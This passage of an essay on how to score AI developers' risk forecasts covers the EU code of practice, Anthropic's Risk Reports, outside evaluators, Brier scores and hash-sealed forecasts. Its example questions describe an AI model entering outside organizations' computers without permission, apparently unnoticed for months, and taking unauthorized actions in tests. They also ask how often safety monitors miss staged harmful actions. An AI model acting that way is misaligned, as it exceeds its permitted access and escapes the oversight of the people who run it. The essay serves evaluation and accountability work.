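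The group also disclosed an error in one of its original graphs. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was at 66 percent of the pace shown in the graph, but 104 percent of the pace the group's model had actually implied. The group reported both figures instead of only the more favorable one, and published a spreadsheet of every quantitative verdict so others can redo the calculation with their own weights.

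A third record, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), grades someone else's forecasts, those of a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. Developers could copy this rule, which makes it harder for a grader to change the standard later, whether to favor the forecasts or to discredit them.

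### What developers now have to forecast

In the EU, developers have a reason to produce dated forecasts of risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, each company defines tiers of risk. For each type of risk with such tiers, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. The chapter's drafters expected it to apply to only five to 15 companies.

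A range alone can't be scored, since "2027 to 2029" might mean the company is 50 or 95 percent sure. A distribution is much better. If a company gives a 20 percent chance of exceeding the tier by the end of 2026, 50 percent by the end of 2027 and 80 percent by the end of 2028, and it happens in mid-2027, the three forecasts score 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04.

The public may never see these estimates. The code calls for companies to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, will also treat what companies tell it about future developments as "subject to change". That is reasonable for a business plan, but it makes it easier for a company to disregard its earlier forecasts.

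According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, the European Commission is considering combining forecasts across the industry. A combined forecast might well be more accurate, and companies might be more candid if nobody could trace a number back to them. But that anonymity would also prevent anyone from using the combined forecast to compare the companies' judgment.

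Anthropic has also published a list of goals, which its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes as a "forcing function" that helps departments work together. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and will report whether it meets them, but says they are not hard commitments. A goal like this is partly a forecast, but meeting it mainly shows that the company can carry out its plans.

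Anthropic has promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports contain judgments about danger but usually no probabilities. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for redacting them and for choosing outside reviewers. Those reviewers can find a bad argument, as METR did in May, but finding a bad argument is different from deciding later whether a prediction came true.

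In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could settle questions that no other outsider can, such as whether OpenAI's research intern did several days' work. But they would need the right to publish a verdict the company dislikes.

| Source | What the developer states | Is it public? | Who decides whether it came true? |
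|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | When its models will exceed a risk tier | Perhaps in summary | Mainly the developer, which defines the tiers |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Safety goals | Yes | Anthropic |
| Risk Reports | Ratings such as "low" | Yes, with redactions | Nobody, though outsiders review the reasoning |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing new by itself | Depends on their terms | Possibly the evaluators |

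None of these arrangements clearly gives an independent judge the job of resolving a developer's forecasts. The standards for independence are also unsettled. The EU code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. In June 2026 the European Commission was still asking experts what independence and qualifications to require (*Call for participants*, 2026).

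### One launch claim as three questions

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it rated the risk from misalignment as "low". Nobody can grade that rating, but Anthropic's reasons for it imply gradable predictions. The three questions below cover what the model does in practice, what it tends to do in a difficult test, and whether anyone would notice. The probabilities are invented, and each question's deadline is 31 March 2027.

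| Event | Probability | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 October 2026, Mythos 5.1 enters an outside organization's computers without that organization's permission, during Anthropic's own tests or internal use | 5% | METR, after searching Anthropic's records |
| Mythos 5.1 takes unauthorized actions in more than 2 percent of at least 500 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's live-internet test | 30% | The institute |
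| Anthropic's monitors miss more than ten of 100 harmful actions that an outside team stages during internal use | 40% | The outside team |

If only the third event happened, the forecasts would score 0.0025, 0.09 and 0.36, an average of 0.15. If a break-in also happened, the average would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50 percent.

METR has to search the records because Anthropic missed its own break-ins for months. The institute needs at least 500 runs because its earlier 122 runs gave only a rough estimate. The questions also need a rule for missing evidence. If the institute doesn't run the test in time, its question should be void. If Anthropic refuses access, the event should count as having happened, because otherwise a company could avoid a bad score by withholding evidence.

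Good answers to all three questions would show that Anthropic understands how its model behaves and how well its monitoring works, which are two of the main reasons it gives for the rating. Even good answers wouldn't prove that the risk of catastrophe is low.

### Whether scoring would make developers say less

One objection is that publishing these forecasts can expose a company to embarrassment it would avoid by publishing nothing. Lawyers would presumably advise companies not to publish, and the public would then know even less than it does now.

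When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it moved away from some firm promises and towards goals that it doesn't treat as binding. The person who led the rewrite explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. Although the stated reason wasn't fear of a bad record, the company now has fewer promises it can clearly break, which is some reason to worry.

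One response is to ask every developer the same 20 questions and score each unanswered question as a forecast of 50 percent. A company that answered only five easy questions and averaged 0.05 on them would get an overall score of 0.20, losing to a rival that answered all 20 and averaged 0.15. This works only if the grader chooses the questions and people care about the score.

Another response is to let developers seal their forecasts. The developer writes down a forecast, adds a long random string, and runs the text through a program that produces a short code called a hash. It publishes the hash immediately and the text on an agreed date. Anyone can then run the text through the same program to check that the developer hasn't changed a word. Without the random string, a rival could try likely forecasts until one produced the same hash.

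A company could exploit sealing by submitting one forecast of 5 percent and another of 95 percent for the same event, then opening only the better one, which would score 0.0025 whatever happened. An outside custodian should therefore hold the sealed forecasts, accept only one per question, and open all of them on the agreed date.

A sealed warning is also easier to grade afterwards than a public one, because the public can't respond to it by taking precautions. But nobody should keep a warning about serious danger secret just to make it easier to grade. A regulator could read the sealed forecasts as soon as the company makes them and act on the alarming ones. The EU code already comes close to this, because the AI Office can see estimates that the public can't. The office would need to keep the original versions and publish them once their dates had passed.
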